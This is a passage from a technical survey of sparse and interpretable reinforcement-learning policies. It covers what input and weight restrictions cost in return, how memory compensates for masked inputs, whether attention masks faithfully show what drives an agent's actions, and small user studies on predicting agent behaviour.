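Every method discussed so far restricts the policy's inputs, terms, weights or memories. This can lower the return, as with the solar plant, where the prototype wrapper's return was 40% lower than the original agent's, or raise it, as in Dodgeball, where sparse attention nearly tripled it. Explaining both results requires distinguishing the return a policy could achieve from the return it reaches through training.

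### The cost of a restriction

Let J(π) be the average return of policy π, and let K be the set of inputs that a restriction keeps. The cost of the restriction is

cost(K) = (highest J of any policy) − (highest J of any policy that reads only K).

Suppose a robot must choose between a red door and a blue door, which are equally likely to hide a reward of 1. Only one door has the reward. A lamp indicates the correct door 90% of the time and a buzzer 70% of the time, with independent errors. Only the lamp is correct in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of episodes, and only the buzzer is correct in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%, so the robot should always follow the lamp.

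| Inputs kept | Best return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp and buzzer | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0.9 | 0 |
| Buzzer | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Removing only the buzzer doesn't lower the return, even though the buzzer carries information about the door. Removing only the lamp lowers the return by 0.2, but removing both lowers it by 0.4, which is more than the sum of the separate losses. In a different version of the task, the reward is behind the red door if the two signals agree and behind the blue door if they differ. A robot with both signals earns 1, but a robot with only one earns 0.5, the same as with none, so a method that tested each signal on its own would discard both.

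Restricting a policy's inputs can't raise the best achievable return. A policy that receives every input can ignore some of them, so the set of unrestricted policies includes every restricted one, and its best policy is at least as good. For the same reason, tightening a restriction can't raise the best achievable return.

### Why restricted policies still win

Training seldom finds the best policy. If it falls short of the best by e_full with all inputs and by e_kept with the restriction, the difference in return that an experiment measures is

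full return − restricted return = cost + e_kept − e_full.

The restricted policy therefore scores higher whenever the restriction reduces training's shortfall by more than its cost.

Suppose the robot has seen the combination "lamp red, buzzer blue" only once in training. There is a 21% chance (0.07/0.34) that the buzzer was correct that time. If it was, the robot may learn to follow the buzzer in this combination, which lowers its return from 0.9 to 0.8. A robot without a buzzer can't make this mistake. This is overfitting, and it gets worse with more inputs because each combination then occurs less often.

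Useless inputs also add noise to learning, as the noise-filtering experiments on Humanoid showed. Some networks are easier to train, as the returns on Dodgeball's training levels suggest.

The measured difference in return between a restricted policy and an unrestricted one is thus a poor estimate of how much return the restriction loses. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the sparse polynomials scored slightly better than dense TD3, but HypeRL did far better than either. The comparison with TD3 can't show whether a six-term formula could have matched HypeRL.

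### When a mask hides the state

A pendulum at the bottom of its swing may be moving left or right, and the correct push depends on the direction. If a mask removes the velocity reading, the two situations look identical, and a policy without memory has to treat them alike. The mask makes the task partially observed, meaning that the current observation no longer contains everything the agent needs.

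Memory can make up for a missing velocity reading. If an agent remembers that a pendulum was at 0.30 radians and sees it at 0.34 a twentieth of a second later, it can estimate the velocity as about 0.8 radians per second. *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) tested this on a pendulum and a cart-pole without velocity readings. Agents with recurrent memory learned good policies, while agents without memory failed. The length of the pole also varied between episodes. An agent that received the velocity but had no memory was less reliable than the recurrent agent because it couldn't infer the pole's length.

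Memory helps only if the missing information appeared in earlier observations. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game Battleship. An agent that observes only whether its last shot hit can remember its earlier shots and reconstruct the grid of hits and misses. But it can't work out where the remaining ships are, so the highest return it can achieve is always lower than that of an agent that sees the ships.

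Wang and Chen (2025), in *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation*, removed whole groups of readings from the 348 that a simulated humanoid provides. They gave the agent an encoder that processes a fixed number of past observations together. The table shows average returns over the last quarter of training, for runs of one and three million steps.

| Readings removed | Readings left | 1 million steps | 3 million steps |
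|---|---|---|---|
| None (TD3 without history) | 348 | 4,092 | not run |
| Forces | 253 | 5,017 | 5,776 |
| Masses and inertia | 218 | 4,248 | 4,387 |
| Velocities | 247 | 3,658 | 4,573 |
| Masses, inertia and forces | 123 | 4,537 | 5,176 |
| Velocities, masses and inertia | 117 | 975 | 2,978 |
| Velocities and forces | 152 | 1,382 | 1,309 |

A third of the readings was enough when it included the velocities. Without the velocities, the history made up for most of the loss as long as the other groups of readings were kept. Wang and Chen attribute the poor result without velocities and forces to a lack of information. But the agent could still have estimated the velocities from successive positions, so it may instead have failed to learn how. Training memory is hard in this task, and two earlier methods with recurrent memory never averaged above 1,300 when any group was missing.

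Several restricted agents beat the agent with all 348 readings, but that agent had no history encoder. The right comparison would have been an agent with both the encoder and all the readings. Tao and colleagues found the same pattern in other simulated robots, where recurrent agents with masked inputs beat memoryless agents with the full state more often than not. Since seeing the full state can't lower the best possible return, they conclude that factors such as the type of network account for much of the difference.

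The memory can work even without training. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. In one agent, this meant training 331,778 of 1,119,746 weights. The untrained memory matched fully trained memory on a wide range of tasks, with modest losses on a few. A random network still mixes recent observations into its state, and the trained layers can learn to extract a velocity from the mixture.

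Memory makes a masked policy's actions harder to explain, which offsets part of the mask's benefit. A policy that reads only the current and previous positions from one sensor bases each action on two numbers, but a recurrent policy with the same sensor may base it on every reading since the episode began.

### Fewer weights in larger networks

Most evidence on sparsity and return concerns weights rather than inputs. In *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022) tested DQN on 15 Atari games and SAC and PPO on five simulated robots, with 50 to 99% of the weights missing. The sparse networks almost always did better than small dense networks with the same number of weights. With 80 to 90% of their weights missing, they usually earned nearly the same return as a full-size dense network. On Qbert, though, no sparse training method matched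 the full-size network at any sparsity.

Gradual pruning during training often gave the best results, while training with a fixed random set of connections did poorly. Sparse networks also tolerated heavy observation noise better on average than dense ones, though Graesser and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

In one experiment, they kept the total number of weights fixed and varied how SAC divided them between actor and critic. Performance dropped sharply when the critic got only 10 to 20% of the weights, but rarely suffered when the actor got only 10%. The actor is the policy, so this supports pairing a simple, readable policy with neural critics, as the sparse polynomials and SMOSE do.

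Larger networks often perform worse in reinforcement learning, unlike in most of machine learning. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether sparsity can change that. They deleted random weights once, before training, and kept the pattern fixed. On four hard control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, dense networks got worse beyond about 17 million weights. Networks of 109 million weights improved as sparsity rose towards 90%, with returns up to 40% above those of equally large dense networks. Networks of the default size, 4.5 million weights, gained a little from mild sparsity and lost a lot from high sparsity.

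At 90% sparsity, the large network still has about 11 million weights, more than twice as many as the complete default network. The benefit seems to come from better training. Many units in the large dense critics stopped responding to any input during training. Re-initializing parts of the network raised the return of large dense networks but not of large sparse ones, which suggests that the sparse networks had kept their ability to learn.

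The follow-up, *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that better network design, such as normalizing each layer's outputs and adding connections that skip layers, mattered more than sparsity. With a good design, the part that encodes observations needed no sparsity. Large critics did best when connections moved during training, but large actors did best with a fixed sparse pattern, because moving connections made the policy unstable. Moving the actor's connections did help in the work by Grooten and colleagues, but their agents had thousands of noise inputs to disconnect. With each part trained in its own way, a network of 362 million weights still learned well.

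Choosing which weights to delete is riskier in wide networks. *Topology-Aware Revival for Efficient Sparse Training* (2026) made Humanoid networks four times wider and deleted 80% of the weights before training. Two selection methods beat the dense network, while a third, SynFlow, lost 97% of its return.

*RNM-TD3* (2026) shows how quickly a gain in return can turn into a loss. It divides the weights into small groups and allows only a few nonzero weights in each, a pattern that some chips can process faster. The table gives returns relative to a dense network, which scores 1.

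| Task | 50% sparse | 75% sparse | 87.5% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Humanoid | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Walker2D | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The abstract describes the method as competitive even at 87.5%, which seems inconsistent with the last column. The gains are also uncertain. On Ant, the dense network's return was 4,453 with a standard deviation of 1,320, so a 14% gain is less than half a standard deviation. The paper explains that failures on Humanoid can occur when a sparse pattern cuts the path from a knee sensor to a leg motor early in training, so that the robot waves its arms and falls over. The rigid pattern probably caused these failures, because a method that could place its weights anywhere kept the full return on Humanoid at 87.5%.

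Some tasks need only a few active units. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Pong agents on top of convolutional layers with fixed random weights. Between 3 and 14 active units in the next layer were enough for best scores of 19 to 21 out of 21. That layer had 32, 64 or 128 units, and the number of active units did not grow in proportion to its size. Each active unit can still depend on the whole screen, so a low count shows that the task is simple for the network but not that a person could easily follow the policy.

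### Policies as short programs

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, asked whether a policy has to give up return to become interpretable. They distilled trained neural networks from a public collection into about 40,000 simpler policies of four kinds: linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (which compare weighted sums of inputs with thresholds) and very small neural networks. The tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. In the Atari games, the simple policies received object positions instead of pixels.

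Two measures were used as substitutes for interpretability because testing so many policies with human volunteers would have been too expensive. The time a computer needs to calculate one action approximates the effort of working out that action by hand, and the size of the program in bytes approximates the effort of reading the whole policy. The measures were kept separate because a deep tree can be quick to use but very long to read.

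For a fair comparison, they rewrote every policy as plain Python code without loops or fast array operations. One linear policy for Mountain Car, with position x and velocity v, became

left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575,
no push = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63,
right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054.

The car takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it pushes right. At the same position with v = −0.01, they are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. In both cases it pushes in the direction it is already moving, which is the way to rock a car out of a valley.

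Before the rewriting, a large and a small policy of the same kind received almost the same score. Afterward, the running times agreed with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas or networks. Small networks could score better on program size than trees with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues ran no user study. Neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean, so the rule about F₁₃ in Ms. Pacman would score very well on both.

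In these experiments, making a policy interpretable did not always lower its return; the effect depended on the task. In Lunar Lander, simpler policies did as well as complicated ones up to a point. A small neural network offered the best compromise there, and a tree did in Pong. Some fairly simple policies solved HalfCheetah, but no policy of any kind solved Seaquest, which has 180 object readings. The number of readings was by far the best predictor of how quickly a good policy could run.

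In Pong, only policies above a certain level of interpretability solved the game, and Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help by preventing overfitting. But the policy they distilled was a large network that plays Pong well, so the more complicated copies must have failed because of how they learned to imitate it or the inputs they received, not because of their complexity.

The threshold for "solved" was also low for the simulated robots. For HalfCheetah it was a return of 3,000, while the large SAC network in the SMOSE experiments averaged 11,810. On average, the distilled policies fell well short of their originals on the simulated robots and Atari games. Kohler and colleagues varied the kind and size of policy, but they did not test the effect of sparsity by removing weights or inputs from the linear formulas and networks.

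### Is there a general trade-off?

Many researchers expect more interpretable models to generally perform worse. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes this trade-off for linear models, where interpretability often means having few nonzero coefficients. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it also arises in reinforcement learning. A linear value function shows what each feature contributes, but it predicts poorly when the effect of one feature depends on another. A neural network can represent such effects, but then nobody can separate the features' contributions.

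Rudin argues that much of the evidence that interpretable models are less accurate is weak. A well-known chart from DARPA, the US defense research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but it has no units and is not based on data. Studies often compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a modern neural network. They also use a fixed dataset, whereas in practice people who understand a model can find errors in the data and improve the next version.

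Rudin's more recent paper, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If there are enough of these models, some are probably simple. Noise makes this more likely, because complex models can't predict it and so lose their advantage. Rudin adds that the argument may not apply to problems with little noise, such as recognizing objects in images, where complex networks dominate.

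That exception covers most of the games and simulated robots in this field. The same action in the same state usually has nearly the same result, which makes these tasks closer to image recognition than to predicting who will fall ill. Reinforcement learning still leaves some room for different policies, because in many states several actions are about equally good. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained several policies on the same expert's decisions, checked that they behaved identically, and found that they could still differ in how much they relied on each input. This shows that a task can have many equally good policies, but not that any of them is simple.

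Yi and colleagues' method fits Rudin's argument better than their own. It learns from a fixed record of past decisions, such as customer data, and estimates a linear value function for each stage, working backward from the last. Ordinary least squares divides by σ, the variation in the data along each direction, so directions with little variation magnify noise. Ridge regression divides by σ + λ instead. Their spectral method allows other rules, called filters. One standard filter divides by σ when it is above a cutoff and ignores the direction otherwise. With σ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, least squares multiplies the noise by 100, ridge regression by about 9, and a cutoff at 0.1 by zero. The method also chooses λ from the data, which avoids the computationally intensive search that an L1 penalty usually needs.

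Yi and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the baselines in simulations and on data from the video platform Kuaishou and the shopping site Taobao. Clicks and purchases are noisy, so Rudin would expect a simple model to do well here. But the result supports linear policies rather than sparse ones, because a direction in the data usually mixes many features, and a policy that ignores one direction still has nonzero coefficients on most features.

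The two sides disagree less about sparsity than about interpretability. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Rudin co-wrote, finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but says that accuracy almost always trades off with sparsity, particularly in extremely small models. A restriction can still help. Tightening it cannot raise the best possible return, but the return that training achieves may rise at first, as it did for RNM-TD3 at 50% sparsity, and fall later.

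### Larger models and harder tasks

Policies that a person can read in full have worked mainly on tasks with at most a few dozen meaningful inputs. The failure on Seaquest and the kernel policies that barely moved in Ant both suggest this limit. Policies with sparse inputs or attention links have worked beyond that limit, on randomly generated video games and on a humanoid with thousands of noise inputs. CW-Net has driven a real car on a closed course.

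Weight sparsity, which does less to help people understand a policy, has been applied to much larger models. *SPAR* (2026) prunes a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and then uses reinforcement learning to recover the lost performance. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, some heavily pruned versions came close to the unpruned model or slightly exceeded it, but they were less robust than it on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the conditions. The tests on real robots covered six tasks and one pruning setting.

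## Whether the visible inputs are the ones that determine the action

Faithfulness is the degree to which the inputs shown as the reason for an action are the ones that determine it. A high return is not evidence of faithfulness, because a policy can play perfectly even when its mask is misleading. The mask may mislead because the choice of inputs itself carries information, because dimmed inputs still reach the policy, or because a highlighted location is some distance from the input that caused it. Even an accurate mask can mislead about the task if other inputs would have worked just as well.

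### When the choice of inputs carries information

Suppose a car must stop at a red light and drive on at a green one. Its camera image has 84 × 84 pixels, and the two in the top corners are white in every frame. A masking network reads the whole image and applies a hard mask that hides all but one of the 7,056 pixels. It leaves the top-left corner visible when the light is red and the top-right corner when it is green. The policy brakes if the visible pixel is on the left and drives on if it is on the right, so it never makes a mistake. But a person who looks at that pixel learns nothing about the light, because the pixel is white whether the light is red or green.

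A masking network that can compute the right action can pass it on through the position of a single visible pixel. Choosing one of 7,056 positions can convey up to 12.8 bits (log₂ 7,056), and specifying one of the 18 Atari actions takes only 4.2 bits.

Image classifiers have learned to encode the class in the choice of which pixels to show. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, which trains a selector together with a predictor that receives only the selected pixels. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with one pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel. The selector recognized the digit, and the predictor learned which pixel positions stood for which digit. Sparsity penalties encourage such codes. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image fully determines its class and has at least as many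 pixels as classes, the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one pixel.

A selector can also leave out an input that determines which other inputs matter. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector could use the blood test to choose the heart scan, then show only the scan. In simulated data with such an input, L2X included it in 24 to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them. The braking controller's state-dependent mask has the same flaw. If it drops the wetness sensor only on dry roads, the policy can use the missing reading as evidence that the road is dry.

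Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise definition. Let v be the selected inputs, a their values, and y the label or action to explain. The selection is encoding if, for some selections that occur in practice,

P(y | inputs v have values a, and the mask chose v) ≠ P(y | inputs v have values a).

If red and green are equally likely, seeing a white top-left corner leaves the probability of braking at 0.5. Knowing that the mask selected that corner raises the probability to 1. A fixed mask cannot encode anything because it always reveals the same inputs.

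Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which trains the predictor on randomly masked inputs so that it cannot learn a code from the selector. The selector then has to find inputs whose values are useful to that predictor. REAL-X always included the deciding input in the simulations above, but a very tight limit on the number of inputs can bring the problem back. When Puli and colleagues allowed it only one input, it left out the deciding input in at least 80% of simulated cases. It also left out the deciding input for every image in a task where a patch's color determined which of two animal pictures set the label.

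These experiments used classifiers, but the mechanism also applies to policies. MaDi trains its masker together with the critic, so the two could develop a code, although MaDi has no sparsity penalty to encourage one. SSINet freezes the policy, which then can't learn a code, but the masker could still find patterns that happen to trigger the right action. AttentionAgent's controller receives only the positions of the selected patches, so all its information comes from the selection. Explaining its actions by what the patches contain therefore relies on information the controller never receives.

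### Dimmed inputs and added noise

A network can amplify the inputs that a soft mask has dimmed. Adding noise makes this harder, since amplifying the pixel also amplifies the noise. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, apply this to image classifiers by replacing each pixel x with

m·x + (1 − m)·n,

where m is its mask value and n is random noise with the same mean and spread as the image. At m = 0.1, the noise is nine times as strong as the pixel's own variation. A network can still recover something by averaging. If 81 dimmed pixels all carry the same signal, their average contains signal and noise in equal strength. The noise also takes its mean and spread from the complete image, so the hidden regions can still reveal whether it is day or night.

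Formby and colleagues also replace the L1 penalty, because a mask can reduce that penalty by dimming the whole image. Their loss pushes the mask's values towards a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, with an average of about 0.29. They describe the explanations as causally sufficient, meaning the visible regions are enough to produce the prediction. But their mask generator reads the whole image and trains together with the classifier, so the choice of regions could still encode the answer. The classifier must also handle unmasked images, which makes such encoding less likely but does not rule it out.

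Noise can also be used to explain a network that is already trained. One method adds noise to the network's internal activations and finds how much each location can tolerate before the prediction gets worse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this method requires a separate optimization for every explanation. A network that predicts masks directly is much faster, but someone has to validate that network too.

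One can also set a soft mask's small values to zero and check whether the policy still acts the same way. Mott and colleagues ran this kind of test by deleting small attention weights.

### Marks displaced from their causes

A convolutional network computes each feature from a window of pixels. In a common Atari network with three convolutional layers, each final feature depends on a window 36 pixels wide, and neighboring windows start 8 pixels apart, so an 84 × 84 screen becomes a 7 × 7 grid. To display attention, researchers usually stretch this grid over the screen, which makes each cell 12 pixels wide. The leftmost window is centered at pixel 18, but its cell is centered at pixel 6. If the network attends to that window because of a ball at pixel 18, the display marks a spot 12 pixels to the left of the ball. At the center of the screen, the window and its cell line up.

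Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, give a general formula for this displacement. For an image of width W and windows of width L that start S pixels apart, a pixel at position l in window number m (counting from zero) is displaced by

D = mS(1 − 1/c) + l(1 − S/(Lc)), where c = 1 + (S − L)/W.

For the ball, m = 0 and l = 18, which gives c = 2/3 and D = 12. If the windows do not overlap, S equals L, so c = 1 and the displacement is zero. Drawing the cells in the right places would also correct the shift, but it would not show where the cause is within the 36-pixel window.

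Their Interpretable Feature Extractor computes and applies its mask before any windows overlap:

1. Convolutional layers with non-overlapping windows turn the screen into a grid of features.
2. A small network gives each location a score, and the scores become attention weights that add up to 1.
3. The weights multiply the features.
4. Ordinary overlapping convolutions process the result and pass it to the rest of the agent.

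This design also makes encoding harder. Each score depends only on its own window, so the ratio between two locations' weights cannot depend on the rest of the screen. In the traffic-light example, the two white corners would have the same relative weight whether the light was red or green. However, the mask is soft, and the scores are divided by a total that every location affects, so each individual weight can still depend on the rest of the screen.

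Pham and Cangelosi built the extractor into a version of Rainbow, an improved DQN, and trained it on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames each. The table gives scores relative to human performance, with the paper's mean and median headings reversed. They appear to be swapped in the paper, since a few very high Atari scores usually pull the mean far above the median.

| Design | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
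| Baseline | 922% | 140% |
| Attention after overlapping convolutions | 955% | 146% |
| Extractor without step 4 | 896% | 134% |
| Full extractor | 944% | 157% |

The full extractor produced more precise masks than the other designs and scored about as well. Pham and Cangelosi report clear and accurate masks in all 57 games, but judged them by eye. Some agents got stuck doing nothing and produced blurred masks, so the researchers repeated training on games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge. They did not test whether changing the marked pixels changed the action. A mask exactly on the ball looks more convincing than one beside it, but without that test it doesn't show that the ball determined the action.

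Transformers can mix information over much larger distances. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the features of a bird's head from the part of a network's output that represents its wing, and the reverse. With the pretrained network DINOv3, predictions from the wrong part were almost as accurate as predictions from the right one. Heads and wings are correlated in real birds, so some of this accuracy would occur without mixing. To account for that, they compared the results with those from a two-stage network that applies hard masks to the original image and processes each part separately. Predictions from the wrong part were much worse there, so most of the effect came from mixing.

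The attention and gates used by Mott and colleagues and by Horsch and colleagues also act on features that mix information from several locations. Even if a token has no open path to the output, the pixels at its location may therefore influence the action through neighboring tokens. MaDi and SSINet mask the pixels themselves, so their masks correctly locate the input they act on, although the masks are soft and can dim a pixel without removing it.

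### Several small sets that work equally well

Suppose the braking controller measures the gap with both a camera and a radar, and the two readings always agree. It needs a total weight of −0.2 on the gap, and any way of dividing that weight between the sensors produces the same actions. An L1 penalty is the same for weights of −0.2 and 0 as for −0.1 and −0.1, because the absolute values add up to 0.2 in both cases. An L0 penalty is lower when only one sensor has a nonzero weight, but it is the same for either sensor. The choice of sensor may then depend on the starting weights, so one training run could keep the camera and another the radar.

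Each mask is faithful to its own policy, but neither shows that the task requires that sensor. The choice of sensor can still matter later, because the policy with the camera may crash in fog where the one with the radar would not.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that controlled a simulated human arm and had to press one of four buttons according to a color on a screen. Since the buttons never moved, the agent could find them from the arm's joint readings without looking. Saliency was higher for these readings than for vision. When the researchers moved the buttons during training, the agents attended significantly more to them. These agents scored −4.5, compared with 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons, because the task was harder.

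Training with several random seeds can reveal such substitutes. If ten runs each keep either the camera or the radar but never both, the two are probably interchangeable. An input that all ten runs keep is more likely to be necessary. There is little direct evidence on how much sparse input sets vary between seeds. Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games and measured how much saliency fell on each type of object. In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm were more alike than agents trained with different ones. But two agents can have the same total saliency on an object, such as a ball, while relying on different pixels.

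### Changing the inputs

The most direct way to test a mask is to intervene on the inputs. Changing hidden inputs should leave the action the same, while sufficiently large changes to visible inputs should sometimes alter it. In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen used interventions to test claims researchers had drawn from saliency maps of game-playing agents. They concluded that such maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but do not explain it. Beylier and colleagues cite the 2020 study's finding that only 7% of interpretability claims had experimental support.

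The test has to rerun the masking network on the changed image. If a tester keeps the original traffic-light mask and changes the light from red to green, the visible pixel stays the same and the car keeps braking, so the mask passes the test. If the masking network runs again, it selects the other corner and the car drives on, which reveals the light's hidden influence. Changing only the visible pixel would not reveal this influence, because the policy does respond to that pixel.

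Changing one input at a time can miss an influence, as with MaDi's single-pixel definition of a distraction. If a policy brakes whenever the camera or the radar detects an obstacle, and both detect one, changing either reading alone won't stop the braking. A tester has to change both readings together.

The replacement values also matter, because a black rectangle may be unlike anything the agent saw in training, and the agent may react to the rectangle itself. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* reports that game-playing agents were sensitive to blackened and blurred pixels. Its method, VisionMask, trains a masking network for a frozen agent and fills the hidden areas with a constant value chosen for each game. Content from other real frames would often look more natural, but the combined image could still be impossible.

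When shown only the regions VisionMask selected, the agents chose their original action in 91% of states in Super Mario Bros. and 95% in Seaquest. These figures make the masks look better than they are because agents repeat a few actions most of the time. In Seaquest, VisionMask's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives rare actions as much weight as common ones, was only 0.47. RISE, an older method that tests random masks, had a similar agreement rate of 92% but an F1 score of 0.27. In one of the paper's individual interventions, removing two Piranha Plants that the mask had marked in a Mario scene changed the agent's action from moving left to jumping right.

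Beylier and colleagues tested their saliency measurements in Breakout, where the agent bounces a ball to destroy bricks. By the end of training, about 60% of the saliency was on the bricks for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C, another algorithm that trains a policy directly. They then changed the bricks' color and calculated

(return after the change − original return) / original return.

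The result approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning they lost nearly all their return, and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Return alone would not have revealed this difference, since QR-DQN originally scored about as well as A2C and PPO. Changing the color of the score display and the wall hardly affected any of the agents.

The experiment supports using saliency maps to flag agents that might fail, but not to measure how much each object matters. A fifth of the saliency for A2C and PPO was on the bricks, yet changing the bricks' color had almost no effect. The agents may have used the bricks' positions instead. Removing or moving bricks would test that, and comparing individual actions would show more than comparing returns.

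In a version of Pong with two balls, Beylier and colleagues tested agents in 100 trials where they could reach only one of the balls. The agents usually chose the ball with higher saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colors. This is better evidence that the saliency maps reflected what the agents were pursuing.

### Retraining on the visible inputs

Another test is to train a new policy on only the inputs the mask keeps. This test works well for fixed masks, as in the maze experiment by Vischer and colleagues. If the new policy performs well, the kept inputs are enough for the task, although the original policy may have used them differently.

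With a state-dependent mask, the new policy can learn the same code as the old one. In the traffic-light example, it would quickly learn that the left corner means "brake". Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) recommend in *Don't be fooled* training one evaluator on randomly masked inputs instead. The evaluator learns what the visible values predict but cannot learn what a particular selection means. Jethani and colleagues introduced this test as EVAL-X. Under it, the measured accuracy of L2X's single pixels fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. To test a policy this way, one would train the evaluator to predict the policy's actions from random parts of the observation.

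EVAL-X can still miss encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes "explanations" of movie-review classifications made by picking words that usually go with the predicted label, without examining how the classifier used them. Ten such words were enough to score 83.7%. EVAL-X can also rank explanations wrongly. In the animal-picture task, Puli and colleagues found that it gave a better score to an encoding selector that hid the deciding color (−0.41) than to one that always showed the same patch (−0.61). They therefore subtract a penalty for any information that the selection conveys beyond the visible values. This lowered the encoding selector's score to −0.87 and left the fixed-patch selector's at −0.61.

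### Which designs guarantee faithfulness

Some designs make it impossible for a hidden input to affect the action. Others only make it unlikely, so their masks need testing. The table applies to policies with no memory of earlier steps.

| Design | Blocks hidden values | Hidden inputs cannot affect the selection | Marks the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hard mask on the inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
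| Decision tree on sensor readings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard mask computed from the whole image | Yes | No | Yes |
| Soft pixel mask, as in MaDi and SSINet | No | No | Yes |
| Interpretable Feature Extractor | No | No | Yes, to within one window |
| Hard gates on convolutional features | Only after the convolutions | No | Only roughly |

A fixed hard mask and a decision tree both guarantee that changing a hidden input cannot change the action at that step. A state-dependent mask could offer the same guarantee if, like a tree, it revealed inputs one at a time and chose each one using only the inputs already visible.

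Even this guarantee covers only the hidden inputs. Some visible inputs may have no effect on a particular action, and the only way to tell which ones affect it is to change them.

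## What people can do with a sparse policy

Even when a policy's hidden inputs cannot affect its actions, the policy is easier to understand only if people can use that fact. Researchers mostly expect that someone who knows which inputs a policy uses will more easily predict what the agent will do, and will notice when it does well for the wrong reason. The evidence on prediction comes from user studies, most of them small, while the evidence on noticing wrong reasons comes mainly from individual cases.

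### Working out the next action

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) reports an online questionnaire about Cart-Pole, completed by 15 people. Each participant worked with three policies: a decision tree, a rule list (a tree in which every test either gives an action or leads to the next test) and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out what the agent would do in five states, then rated how easy the policy was to understand and use. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them.

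Silva and colleagues based these conclusions on ratings and completion times, which measure effort but not whether the answers were correct. They had also simplified the network to make the task less frustrating, removing its activation functions and reducing its weights to two values. When participants saw the full network afterward, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

In Cart-Pole, the readable tree achieved a nearly perfect average return of 499.5 out of 500. In Lunar Lander, turning the best soft tree into a hard one lowered the return from 98 to −88. People might have found the hard tree just as easy to follow, even though its agent lands badly.

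Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested another way to shorten an explanation, by describing only how a policy differs from one the person already knows. Participants memorized the policy of a maze player called Alice, who moves up when her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays put if blocked. They then predicted another player's moves from decision trees. Complete trees had an action at every leaf, while contrastive trees had only "same as Alice" at some leaves. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones nine or ten.

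Of the 87 people recruited, 36 failed the practice questions. The other 51 predicted eight moves each.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete tree |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete tree |

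Accuracy did not differ significantly. People took about as long with a small contrastive tree as with a complete tree twice its size, perhaps because they also had to recall what Alice would do. Counting leaves or terms therefore underestimates the effort when an explanation relies on something the reader has to remember.

Participants still predicted about one move in six wrong, even though they had passed a practice test and the trees matched the policies in at least 99% of states. With 85% accuracy per move and independent errors, a person would predict ten moves in a row correctly only 20% of the time. However, the policies were random rules rather than trained agents, and a trained agent's moves might be easier to predict because they serve a purpose.

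### Predicting failures from examples and concepts

Prototypes may help people judge when to rely on an agent. In a user study by Kenny and colleagues, people who used PW-Net calibrated their trust better and performed the task better than people who had standard explanations or none.

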